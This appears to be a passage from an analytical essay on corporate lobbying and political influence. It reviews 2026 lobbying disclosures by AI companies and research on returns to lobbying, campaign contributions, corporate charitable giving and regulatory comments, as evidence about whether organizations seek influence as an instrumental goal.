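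Charities spend little on lobbying partly because the law limits them. A US charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work, and one that opts for a fixed limit may spend at most \$1 million a year on it. Their low spending is therefore weak evidence that they have little interest in influence.

Researchers estimate the share of public companies that lobby by matching lobbying reports to Compustat, a database of company accounts that also includes firms that don't lobby. A similar estimate for charities, universities or cities would need a full list of them and a measure of how much each depends on federal decisions.

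### Three AI companies in the third quarter of 2026

Sources disagree on the total that even a few companies spent on lobbying. According to Infobae (2026), Nvidia reported spending \$2.15 million from July to September 2026, Anthropic \$2.11 million and OpenAI \$1.53 million. These add up to \$5.79 million, and Exame (2026) gives the same sum after rounding. But *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a combined figure of about \$7.5 million.

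Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. The Act lets a business calculate its expenses using either the Act's own definition of lobbying (Method A) or the definition in the tax rules for businesses (Method C). The tax definition includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the general public, which the Act's definition omits. According to Infobae, Nvidia used the tax definition while the other two used the Act's.

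This is a good reason not to read much into Nvidia's \$40,000 lead over Anthropic, since Nvidia's figure may include costs that Anthropic could leave out, though it doesn't explain the gap. The amounts the three companies reported add up to \$5.79 million, whichever methods they used.

Fees that outside lobbying firms reported are a much better explanation. The method box doesn't apply to those firms. For example, one firm's report for the last quarter of 2025 in the U.S. Senate (2026) database lists \$120,000 as income and leaves expenses and method blank. All three companies hire such firms. Nvidia's include Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and BGR, according to Legis1. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, lists a payment from OpenAI to Miller Strategies separately from the \$1.02 million that OpenAI spent in the first quarter of 2026.

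Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day* gives each company's figure for the second quarter, April to June. These figures can also be checked against POGO's finding that combined spending rose by 22 per cent that quarter, which implies a total of about \$6.1 million.

| Millions of dollars, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own report | 1.25 | 2.15 |
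| Anthropic's own report | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI's own report | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Sum of the three | 4.42 | 5.79 |
| POGO's total | about 6.1 | about 7.5 |
| Difference | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |

The difference stayed about the same while the companies' own spending rose by almost a third. Outside firms often charge a fixed monthly fee, which would produce this pattern.

Nvidia's figures are consistent with this. Infobae puts the company's spending for 2026 so far at \$6.04 million, but Nvidia's own three reports add up to \$4.69 million, leaving \$1.35 million unexplained, or \$450,000 a quarter. Those reports show a rise of 72 per cent between the second and third quarters. Adding \$450,000 to both quarters reduces the rise to 53 per cent, close to Infobae's 53.5 per cent. Anthropic, which doesn't use the tax definition, has a similar gap. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending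 exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic's spending for the last quarter of 2025 as \$1.1 million, whereas LegiList, which tabulates the filings, shows that the company itself reported \$840,000.

Adding up every outside firm's report for the quarter would show whether fees are the explanation. If they are, \$7.5 million is probably too high. The official guidance on the Act tells organizations that report for themselves to include what they pay outside firms. If the three companies followed it, adding the firms' income counts the same money twice, and \$5.79 million is the better total. Meta alone reported \$5.9 million for the same quarter, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, so the three AI companies together spent either more than Meta or slightly less, depending on which total is right.

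### Why spending does not measure capture

Even an accurate total would measure only effort, and the reports don't show which outcome a company wanted. In 2026 both Nvidia and Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns exports of advanced chips, in their reports. Nvidia sells those chips and has publicly opposed tighter export controls, while Anthropic has publicly argued for them. Someone who read only the filings might well conclude that the two companies were on the same side.

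Many companies lobby to prevent change, and their success leaves no visible change in the law. A tax exemption that lasts thirty years because its beneficiaries blocked every repeal attempt looks the same in the statute book as one that nobody challenged. Bombardini and Trebbi regard this as one of the main obstacles in the field. It is a large one, since de Figueiredo and Richter concluded that most lobbying defends existing policy.

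Identifying capture also requires a judgement about the public interest. If a solar company wins a subsidy, we can't call the result capture without knowing whether the subsidy was good policy. Bombardini and Trebbi consider a full estimate of how far lobbying distorts policy one of the most elusive goals of the research, and warn readers not to expect an answer to whether lobbying is good or bad.

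Kang (2016) used software to identify 538 energy policies in 445 bills from the Congress of 2007 and 2008, and tracked each policy individually, even when legislators moved it from a failed bill into one that passed. Congress enacted 8 per cent of the policies overall, but only 1 per cent of those that nobody lobbied on and 24 per cent of those on which two or more industry groups lobbied.

That difference may arise simply because lobbyists worked on proposals that already had a good chance of passing. Kang modelled lobbying as a contest between coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy companies, and estimated that it changed a policy's chance of enactment by less than half a percentage point. About 40 per cent of the spending cancelled out because groups were on opposite sides. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that the model is wrong somewhere, partly because the estimated effect remains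 tiny even when a group has no opponent. Still, the result shows how misleading a raw comparison between lobbied and unlobbied bills could be.

Other studies use events outside a firm's control. When a senator from a firm's home state joins a committee that deals with the firm's business, the firm gains a better-placed ally for reasons that have little to do with its own performance. Huneeus and Kim used such changes to estimate how lobbying affects a firm's sales. This partly avoids the problem that successful firms have more money to lobby with, but it doesn't identify which policies changed. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied regulation by comparing interest groups' comments to agencies with the final rules. They found that agencies moved towards what business commenters wanted but not towards what other commenters wanted.

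In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Jiseon Kim and colleagues (2025) used large language models to identify from lobbying reports whether a group supported a bill, opposed it or was only engaging with it. The models rely on phrases that some lobbyists include voluntarily, such as "in support of". Where a report contains no such phrase, a second model predicts the position from the group's links to other groups and bills. The data cover about 12,000 interest groups and 42,000 bills. Researchers could use the data to check whether bills fail more often when companies oppose them, although the predicted positions depend on the assumption that a group behaves like others with similar links. Colorado takes a simpler approach and requires lobbyists to state whether they support, oppose or are monitoring each bill.

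## Estimates of what firms gain from lobbying

Lobbying reports show what organizations pay for influence, but Goal Realization depends on what they get for it. If a dollar of lobbying brings back less than a dollar, an organization that lobbies has less left to spend on whatever it values. Influence would then be a poor instrumental goal even for an organization with no scruples about seeking it. Most estimates concern firms, because a firm's gains come in the same dollars as its costs. (For universities, economists have to count grants instead.)

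The return on lobbying is the gain $G$ that lobbying causes, less its cost $C$, divided by its cost:

$$r = \frac{G - C}{C}.$$

The hypothetical oil company that paid \$1 million for a change worth \$4 million had a return of 3, or 300 per cent. Real returns are harder to calculate because nobody can observe what Congress would have done if a firm hadn't lobbied. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, with very different results.

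### The 22,000 per cent return

The best-known estimate comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), which studied a tax holiday in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. At the time, the US taxed its companies on their worldwide profits, but a company could put off the tax on foreign profits until it brought the money home. The Act temporarily cut the top rate on foreign profits brought home from 35 per cent to 5.25 per cent.

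A blog post from the same year, *\$283M Lobbying Cost; \$62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), quotes the main figures. Of 476 firms with usable data, 93 had lobbied for the lower rate. Those 93 spent \$282.7 million on lobbying and saved \$62.5 billion in tax:

$$\frac{62{,}500}{282.7} \approx 221.$$

After subtracting the dollar spent, the return is \$220 on each dollar, or 22,000 per cent. The drug maker Eli Lilly, for example, reported spending \$8.52 million on lobbying for the tax break and gained more than \$2 billion, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

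The division is correct, but the result isn't a causal return. The 93 firms brought home \$208 billion and saved about 30 cents on each dollar, roughly the most the Act could give. This counts as their true saving only if they would otherwise have brought home the same money and paid the full 35 per cent on it. Many would presumably have left the money abroad, as they had been doing.

The other 383 firms did not lobby but brought home about \$90 billion at the same low tax rate. A firm that lobbied could therefore have saved just as much tax without doing so, provided the other 92 still succeeded.

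Congress might also have passed the tax holiday without the lobbying. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes how the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal and the European Union had responded with tariffs. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about \$50 billion, and companies were competing to suggest tax cuts that would use the money. If lobbying raised the holiday's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the expected gain for the firms that lobbied would be \$6.25 billion, and their return would fall from 22,000 to about 2,100 per cent. This correction alone doesn't make the lobbying look like a bad investment, because an increase of less than half a percentage point would have been enough for the firms as a group to break even.

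The estimate is also based on a campaign already known to have succeeded. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to ask for a second tax holiday. According to Chen and colleagues, the coalition spent \$760,000 and gave up in March 2012, a return of minus 100 per cent. A fair average would include failed campaigns like this one, which rarely make the news.

### A second estimate from the same tax holiday

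Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of lobbying with an instrument, which is something that changes how much a firm lobbies but is not otherwise connected to how much it gains. They used the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most campaign money from the firm in the previous election cycle. A firm whose top recipient was conservative would have less need to lobby for a tax cut, since that member probably favoured one already. Among 511 firms with foreign operations, those with more conservative top recipients did spend less on lobbying.

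| Method | Tax saved per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues, simple ratio | \$221 |
| Chen and colleagues, total lobbying, no instrument | \$21.60 |
| Chen and colleagues, total lobbying, with instrument | \$7.21 |
| Chen and colleagues, increase in lobbying, with instrument | \$32.35 |

(Chen and colleagues' figures are for a median-sized firm that spends, or adds, \$1 million.)

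They emphasize the \$32.35, but the \$7.21 is better supported. An instrument is only useful if it predicts lobbying well, and they cite 8.94 as the lowest acceptable score on a standard test of this. Their instrument scores 2.79 for increases in lobbying, which the \$32.35 relies on, and 39.59 for total lobbying, which the \$7.21 relies on. The \$7.21 implies a return of about 620 per cent, which is still very high but about a thirty-fifth of the 22,000 per cent.

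Even the \$7.21 may overstate the return. Chen and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds, partly because they leave out money that firms spent on the issue in earlier years. A more basic problem is that every firm got the same discount. A firm's lobbying could raise its own savings only by changing details of the law in its favour or by making the whole holiday more likely, which would also benefit other firms. It seems more likely that firms with the most money abroad lobbied hardest. The instrument is supposed to rule this out, but firms choose their allies, and an oil company and a software company probably have different allies in Congress as well as different amounts of money abroad.

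### Inferring the return from what firms do

Another approach is to model how firms decide to lobby and find the version of the model that best fits their behaviour. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, an earlier version of her 2016 study, did this for the 538 energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008. In her model, a policy has some chance $\pi$ of becoming law if none of four industry groups lobbies on it. If one group spends $s$ in support, the chance rises to

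$$p = \frac{\pi + \beta s^{\gamma}}{1 + \beta s^{\gamma}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how effective money is and $\gamma$ measures how slowly extra money loses its effect. She estimates $\gamma$ at about 0.29, which means that a group has to spend about eleven times as much to double its effect.

Kang estimates that lobbying by all the groups together changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.054 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 points at most. The estimated average return is nonetheless 137 to 152 per cent, depending on the industry.

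The two results are compatible because the policies are worth so much. Suppose a subsidy is worth \$500 million to a firm, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. The expected gain is

$$0.0005 \times \$500{,}000{,}000 = \$250{,}000.$$

If the lobbying costs \$100,000, the return is 150 per cent. If the same subsidy were worth \$5 million to a small company or charity, the same change in the odds would gain it \$2,500, which wouldn't pay for much of a lobbyist's time. If Kang is right, lobbying is profitable for organizations with a great deal at stake, and Goal Realization holds much less widely for federal lobbying than the word "wide" suggests.

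It is tempting to read her returns as proof that lobbying pays, but the model assumes that it does. The public record doesn't give what a group spent on each policy or what the policy was worth to it. Kang fills the gaps by assuming that a group lobbies only when its expected gain exceeds its cost, and that it keeps spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar. Under these assumptions the average return has to be positive. Its size also depends heavily on $\gamma$. Since the effects are so small, the expected gain is close to $As^{\gamma}$ for some constant $A$. The last dollar then brings in one dollar when

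$$\gamma A s^{\gamma - 1} = 1, \quad\text{so that}\quad As^{\gamma} = \frac{s}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.29, each dollar spent on lobbying brings in about \$3.50 on average, a return of about 250 per cent. Kang's figures are lower largely because she also subtracts a fixed cost of entering the contest over each policy.

Kang has some evidence that the values she infers are realistic. In 27 cases the bill stated how much the government would spend, and the average was \$736 million. Most of these cases concerned renewable energy, and in her model, policies aimed at that industry are worth \$770 million on average. The comparison isn't exact, because a company that receives a grant usually has to spend most of it on the project. She also reports similar results with other entry costs and with a different formula for $p$.

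Lobbying against a policy seems to work much better than lobbying for it. In Kang's model, \$3 million spent in support of a policy that would otherwise have no chance raises its chance by 0.05 points. The same amount spent against a policy that would otherwise certainly pass lowers its chance by 1.2 points. A supporter has to win in committee, on the floor of both chambers and with the president, while an opponent needs to win only once. But the margin of error for opponents is wide enough to include no effect, and the difference may disappear with another formula. Where both sides lobbied, about 20 per cent of the effects cancelled out. (A figure of 40 per cent also appears in Kang's paper, but as an invented example of the calculation.)

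Kang warns that her results don't show what would happen if Congress banned lobbying. She takes the list of policies as given, so her model can't account for proposals that industry persuaded legislators not to introduce.

### The climate bill of 2009

*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) found a much larger effect on a single bill. The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Companies spent over \$700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago.

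Meng and Rode estimated what each firm stood to gain or lose by comparing its share price with the bill's odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. If a firm's share price tended to fall when the odds rose, investors evidently thought the bill would hurt the firm. Meng and Rode then compared these expected gains and losses with each firm's lobbying, and used a model of a lobbying contest to estimate how the bill would have fared without lobbying.

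They conclude that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent in EPIC's summary. Some accounts give 12 points, a figure from an earlier version of the study, whose abstract is on Rode's page at the University of Chicago. That version put the drop at up to 12 points and the expected global cost of the lost climate protection at \$45 billion. The published version, which should take precedence, gives 13 points and \$60 billion (in 2018 dollars). The estimate that firms earned average returns of more than 400 per cent comes from the earlier version.

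The effect is hundreds of times larger than Kang's average. Companies spent far more on this bill than on a typical energy policy, but that explains only part of the difference. In Kang's formula, a single opponent spending the whole \$700 million would lower a 55 per cent chance of passing by about 3 points, and four opponents spending a quarter of it each would lower it by about 7. Either her formula underestimates the effect of lobbying on very prominent bills, or Meng and Rode's model attributes to lobbying some of the effect of other causes. In both studies, though, opponents' spending had more effect per dollar than supporters' spending.

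Meng and Rode's estimate also gives some evidence of how much lobbying harms others. If they are right, the expected loss to the world was more than \$80 for each dollar that companies spent lobbying for or against the bill. Lobbying by the companies that opposed the bill could have this effect even if they didn't want the loss or believe it would happen.

Evidence from share prices also suggests that opponents had a lot at stake. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, 2024) found that the shares of large anti-climate lobbyists rose when Waxman-Markey failed and fell when the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy, was announced. These price changes show what the laws were worth to those firms, but not whether their lobbying changed the outcome. Firms that spent more on anti-climate lobbying also earned higher stock returns overall. Leippold thinks this is probably a risk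 premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares that future climate policy could hurt. A study that only compared the stock returns of firms that lobby and firms that don't could mistake this premium for a gain from lobbying.

### Politicians who change committees

In *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim (2018) estimate how much lobbying adds to a firm's revenue, using local politicians' changes of committee as an instrument. They weight each committee by how many of the bills the firm had previously lobbied on went through it, so a new seat on the agriculture committee counts far more for a seed company than for a bank. They find that 10 per cent more lobbying causes 3 per cent more revenue.

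Taken literally, this estimate implies a very large return. In most industries, the median firm that lobbies spends between \$30,000 and \$60,000 a year. Suppose a firm with sales of \$1 billion spends \$50,000 on lobbying. Spending another \$5,000 would raise its sales by \$30 million. At a profit of 5 cents per dollar of sales, it would gain \$1.5 million, or \$300 for each extra dollar spent on lobbying, which is more than the simple ratio for the tax holiday.

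The instrument may affect revenue in ways other than through lobbying. A senator who joins the right committee might help a large employer in her state without any lobbying, because its workers vote for her. The method would then attribute the whole gain to lobbying. Huneeus and Kim's estimate is also about ten times larger than a plain comparison of firms gives. If the plain comparison were too high because successful firms have more money for lobbying, the corrected estimate should be smaller. They think the gap shows how much the correction matters, but it could equally be a sign that the instrument affects revenue in these other ways.

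Lobbying can lower productivity across the economy if it lets favoured firms grow at the expense of more efficient ones. Huneeus and Kim concluded in a 2018 draft that lobbying reduces US productivity by 22 per cent, but in a later version they conclude that eliminating it would raise productivity by 6 per cent. Both versions use committee changes and the same general type of model, so the economy-wide figure evidently depends heavily on modelling choices.

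*Lobbying, trade, and misallocation* (Choi, 2025) also combines an instrumental variable with a model of US firms, and links the gains from lobbying to the size of a firm's market. When trade becomes cheaper, exporters lobby more, because a favourable rule is worth more to a firm that sells more. Growth and influence can therefore make each other more useful, so a firm may have reason to pursue both.

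### What investors think lobbying is worth

If lobbying is profitable, a law that makes it harder should lower the share prices of firms that lobby. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* tests this with a US law that tightened lobbying disclosure, banned many gifts from lobbyists and made some former officials wait longer before they could lobby. Over the three days around the law's signing on 14 September 2007, the shares of 482 firms that had lobbied fell by about 0.7 per cent relative to the market.

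However, after controlling for share price, size and other traits, the study found no significant difference between these firms and firms that hadn't lobbied. Shares did fall further at firms that lobbied more, by an extra 1.9 per cent over 11 days for each additional percentage point of assets spent on lobbying. A percentage point is a large difference, since the average firm in the sample spent only 0.14 per cent of its assets on lobbying.

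The date also makes the result hard to interpret. Congress had passed the bill weeks earlier, so the signing should have surprised few investors. The shares of these firms didn't move significantly when the bill was introduced or when it passed either chamber. The signing also came on the day a run began on the British bank Northern Rock, early in the financial crisis, when many things were moving share prices.

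The same study reviews earlier work with mixed findings. Hill and colleagues (2013) found that shareholders value lobbying, and Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2015) found that firms that lobbied lost value after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribery and fraud in 2006. But Coates (2012) found that politically active firms do not appear to serve their shareholders' interests, and Skaife, Veenman and Werner (2013) found that chief executives of firms that lobby earn significantly more than other chief executives, and that this pay lowers the value of their firms.

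Lobbying may be useful to a chief executive even if it brings shareholders low returns. If she uses the firm's lobbyists to protect her position or enjoy time with senators, lobbying serves her goals at the expense of the firm's. Goal Realization could then be true of the executive but false of the firm, and a study of share prices would measure only the effect on the firm.

### Why firms spend so little

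The high estimates are puzzling because one would expect firms to keep spending more on lobbying until the returns fell to an ordinary level. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock observed that campaign contributions are small compared with the value of the government favours they are supposed to buy. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) described the average returns that such comparisons imply as "astronomically high". Kang finds the same pattern in lobbying. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a summary of her research, estimates that the energy policies before Congress were worth over \$400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent \$160 million over the period, or 4 cents for every \$100 at stake.

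The returns to lobbying may be much lower than they look. Simple ratios of gains to spending leave out failed campaigns and count every favourable law as a result of lobbying. Reported spending is also only part of what influence costs.

Another explanation is that a high average return doesn't mean the next dollar will earn as much. In Kang's model, groups already spend the right amount, because the first few thousand dollars have most of the effect. Returns also diminish in Chen and colleagues' formula, where savings rise with the cube root of spending. The first \$1 million saves the median firm \$7.21 million, but the last dollar of that million saves only about \$2.40. By this formula the firm should have spent about \$3.7 million, yet more than half the firms in the sample reported no lobbying. Diminishing returns therefore explain why firms that lobby don't spend more, but they don't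 explain why so many firms don't lobby.

Kang suggests that the market for influence doesn't work smoothly. If \$100,000 of lobbying is worth \$250,000 to a client, a lobbyist could charge more than \$100,000, yet lobbyists apparently don't. She suspects that only certain firms and associations have access to the market, which fits the evidence that starting to lobby is costly. She also cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that each member of a group has a reason to let the others pay. A company that expected to save \$10 million from the 2004 tax holiday had little reason to hire lobbyists when Eli Lilly, with \$2 billion at stake, was going to hire them anyway.

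Ansolabehere and colleagues argued instead that most campaign money isn't an investment. People give because they want to take part in politics, so there's no reason to expect their giving to rise until it stops being profitable. Chen and colleagues likewise allow that some corporate political spending is consumption by managers. This would explain why budgets are modest, but it would also weaken the case for instrumental convergence, because the spending would not be a means to the firm's final goal.

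Firms may also be unable to tell what their lobbying achieves. Suppose a company lobbies for ten policies a year and raises each one's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. It would wait 200 years, on average, for a policy to pass that would have failed without its lobbying. Even if the lobbying were an excellent investment, the company's directors couldn't learn this from experience, and a rival that had decided lobbying was a waste of money would have seen no evidence that it was wrong.

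## Campaign money, charitable giving, think tanks and model bills

Companies also seek influence in ways that lobbying reports leave out. They finance election campaigns, give to charities that politicians care about, fund think tanks and help write bills for state legislatures. A firm that reports little lobbying may therefore be spending more in these other ways.

Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, added up as many of these channels as they could for the large American companies in the S&P 500 in 2015 and 2016. Their total includes lobbying, campaign contributions, the politically motivated part of charitable giving, and the estimated value of a firm's connections to officials and of its workforce as a bloc of voters. The average is about \$7 million per firm, or 0.05 per cent of revenue, while such firms typically spend 5 to 10 per cent of revenue on research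 or on marketing. The total is probably too low, because they had to leave out donations to groups that don't name their donors. It also can't include threats. A company that could credibly threaten to fund a senator's opponent might get its way without spending anything.

### Contributions to candidates

A 1907 law bans corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates. A company can instead set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects money mainly from employees and shareholders and may give a candidate no more than \$5,000 per election.

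Early studies compared firms that gave more with firms that gave less. Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov (2010) found that firms that supported more candidates later had higher stock returns, while Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang (2012) found that contributions were associated with lower returns. These studies have the same weakness as those comparing firms that lobby with firms that don't, and successful firms may also be better at picking winning candidates.

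Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in a study they summarized for the Cato Institute, used close elections to get around this problem. When two candidates finish almost level, luck largely decides who wins, and so which firms end up with a friend in office. They compared the share prices of firms that had backed a narrow winner with those of firms that had backed a narrow loser. Suppose a friend in office is worth $v$ to a firm, and investors gave the candidate a chance $p$ of winning. The share price before the election already includes $pv$. A win adds $(1-p)v$ and a loss removes $pv$, so the difference between them is

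$$(1-p)v - (-pv) = v.$$

The comparison therefore recovers the full value of the connection even though investors had partly anticipated it.

Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 18,744 races for Congress, governorships and state legislatures between 1980 and 2010. A win for the favoured candidate raised a firm's share price by an average of 0.05 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The final study rules out an average effect above 0.3 per cent.

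This is strong evidence against large favours, but it doesn't show that contributions are a bad investment. The median firm in the data is worth about \$1 billion and gives \$3,750 per election cycle, spread over several races. For that firm, 0.3 per cent of its value would be \$3 million, or 800 times what it gave. Fowler and colleagues accept that contributing could be worthwhile for the firm. But PACs raise most of their money from individuals, and Fowler's team calculates that nobody in the firm, including the chief executive, would gain enough to justify a personal donation. This fits the view of Ansolabehere and colleagues that most campaign money isn't an investment.

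A sample of close races also leaves out politicians who are almost certain to win. The chair of the House committee that writes tax law may have more to offer donors than anyone in the sample. To cover a wider range of races, Fowler and colleagues examined 119 Senate campaigns in which a betting market had tracked each candidate's odds. Donors' share prices didn't respond significantly when the odds changed.

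Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, applied a similar method to special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, and found a much larger effect. Few other races happen on the same day, so a change in share prices is easier to attribute to the result. Over three to seven days, firms that had backed a narrow winner outperformed firms that had backed a narrow loser by 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of their value. In the published version, the gap is about 3 per cent.

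Akey concedes that a contribution of a few thousand dollars could hardly be worth so much. He treats the contribution as a sign of a broader relationship, since firms in his sample spent \$19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress. But Fowler and colleagues also found no effect when they looked only at Senate races or only at firms with many connections. Their study is the better guide to the typical donation because it covers thousands of races, while close special elections are rare.

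A politician's help may not be enough to get a company what it wants. In Akey's example, John Thune, a former lobbyist for a railway company, received a contribution from it before he narrowly won a Senate seat in 2004. In his first year, he inserted a provision into a transport bill that let the company apply for nearly \$2.5 billion in federal funding, but another government body rejected the application as too risky for taxpayers.

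Studies of Brazil have found clearer gains. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015) found that public-works firms that backed a candidate from the ruling Workers' Party for the federal legislature could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their contribution if the candidate won. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, those contracts would earn the firm at least \$1.40 for each dollar it gave. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) found that politically connected firms won more and larger contracts after close mayoral races. Goal Realization may therefore depend on what the officials control.

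American firms also appear to use one channel when another is closed to them. Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, found that firms constrained by contribution limits spent \$549,000 to \$1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle. A limit of a few thousand dollars seems unlikely to cause all of that, so the firms that reach it may care more about politics. Walmart, by contrast, contributes little to members of Congress from its home state of Arkansas. Bombardini and Trebbi say it doesn't need to, because so many of those members' constituents have a stake in the company. Both cases suggest that firms treat contributions as a means to influence and give less when they have another way to get it.

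### State policy after Citizens United

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. This led to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on the same condition. Super PACs spent about \$60 million in the 2010 elections and just over \$800 million in 2018, according to Bombardini and Trebbi's earlier review. AI companies now also fund super PACs.

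Super PACs have to name their donors. The nonprofits that don't have to may spend no more than half their money on politics, but Bombardini and Trebbi explain how a chain of them can get around this limit. The first group spends 50 cents of each dollar on politics and grants the rest to a second group, which spends 25 cents and grants the rest to a third. Since

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1,$$

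nearly the whole dollar can end up in politics without anyone naming the company that gave it.

The ruling also made it possible to study the effect on state policy, because about half the states had banned such corporate spending and lost their bans at the same time. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) compared these states with the others. They found that states that lost a ban adopted policies more favourable to corporations on matters that affect companies broadly, but did not shift on other matters.

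This result is compatible with the null result of Fowler and colleagues, which also held for elections after 2010 alone. A cut in a state's corporate tax helps companies that backed the losing candidate as much as those that backed the winner, so a comparison between the two groups would not show this benefit. The policies may also have changed because the new spending helped elect politicians who already favoured business, rather than because politicians rewarded their donors.

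It is less clear that shareholders benefited. According to Akey, Coates's 2012 study found that after a court decision loosened restrictions on political donations, firms that donated had lower market values relative to their assets than firms that didn't.

### Gifts in the right congressional district

Charitable gifts can please a politician too, since members of Congress like to take credit for a new youth centre or housing project. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) used tax returns to study grants from 324 foundations that belong to large American companies. The average foundation gave nearly \$6 million a year between 1998 and 2014.

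They measured how much each member of the House mattered to each firm by counting the firm's main lobbying issues that came before the member's committees. For firm $f$, district $d$ and Congress $t$, the count is

$$I_{fdt} = \sum_c \sum_i l_{fit}\, x_{ic}\, M_{cdt},$$

where $l_{fit}$ is 1 if issue $i$ is a top issue for the firm, $x_{ic}$ is 1 if committee $c$ deals with that issue, and $M_{cdt}$ is 1 if the district's representative sits on that committee. If a bank lobbies mainly on banking and its local representative joins the committee on financial services, the count rises by one.

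Bertrand and colleagues looked at whether a firm's charitable giving in a district changed when the representative's committees or the firm's issues changed. Simply comparing districts would be misleading. Bank of America, for example, has many employees in New York and would give to charities there anyway, and New York's representatives have their own reasons to join committees that deal with finance.

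They found that a 10 per cent rise in the issue count goes with about 0.4 per cent more charitable giving in the district and 6.4 per cent more in PAC contributions. If PAC money is entirely political, the ratio of the two responses gives the share of charitable giving that is political:

$$\frac{0.040}{0.637} \approx 6.3\%.$$

That share of the \$18 billion that American corporations gave to charity in 2014 is \$1.13 billion, 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in the 2014 election cycle and about 35 per cent of reported federal lobbying spending that year.

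The percentage assumes that a better committee seat raises the value of a campaign dollar and a charity dollar by the same proportion. If the proportion is twice as large for the campaign dollar, the political share doubles to 12.6 per cent. The total is also an extrapolation, because foundations made only \$5.5 billion of the gifts and companies don't have to report who receives the rest. Political motives might be more or less common in the rest.

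Corporate charitable giving to a district falls when its representative leaves Congress, and it later recovers. PAC contributions follow the same pattern. A nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board is more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a nonprofit without one that is of similar size and type and in the same state. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave \$6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a representative on the Financial Services Committee, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees.

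The gifts follow the politician's usefulness to the firm, which matters for instrumental convergence because it fits the claim that firms seek influence as a means to profit. But by the main estimate, about 94 per cent of corporate giving has no political motive, and Bertrand and colleagues did not measure whether the gifts obtained anything in return.

### Charities that comment on rules

Before making a rule, a federal agency usually has to publish a draft and invite comments, often for 30 to 60 days. Businesses and nonprofits both respond, and an agency may give more weight to a company's argument if an apparently independent charity makes it too.

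In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations. They found that a grant made the recipient 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor, and that the two comments tended to be similar. The similarity didn't come from groups using the same words to argue opposite sides. When a firm's recent grantees commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the firm's comments.

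Bombardini and Trebbi describe the last result as rules evolving in ways that benefit the donor, but the measure doesn't show that. An agency's text could resemble a company's comment because the agency discussed the company's argument at length and then rejected it. The study is better evidence that firms gain attention from regulators than that they gain favourable rules.

It also isn't clear that firms donate in exchange for comments. A firm may give to groups that already agree with it, and the money may let them hire someone to write a comment. Either way, the agency would hear more from the firm's allies and wouldn't know about the grants. That would be a mild form of regulatory capture if the final rule also shifted in the firm's favor and the public was worse off as a result.

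When AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana that had received money from AT&T's foundation submitted a comment, though the merger had no obvious connection to homelessness. If the shelter wrote to keep its donor happy, it was seeking resources for its mission, as the thesis predicts, but its influence served the company. In that case, counting nonprofits that comment on rules would overstate how many seek influence for their own purposes.

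### Think tanks

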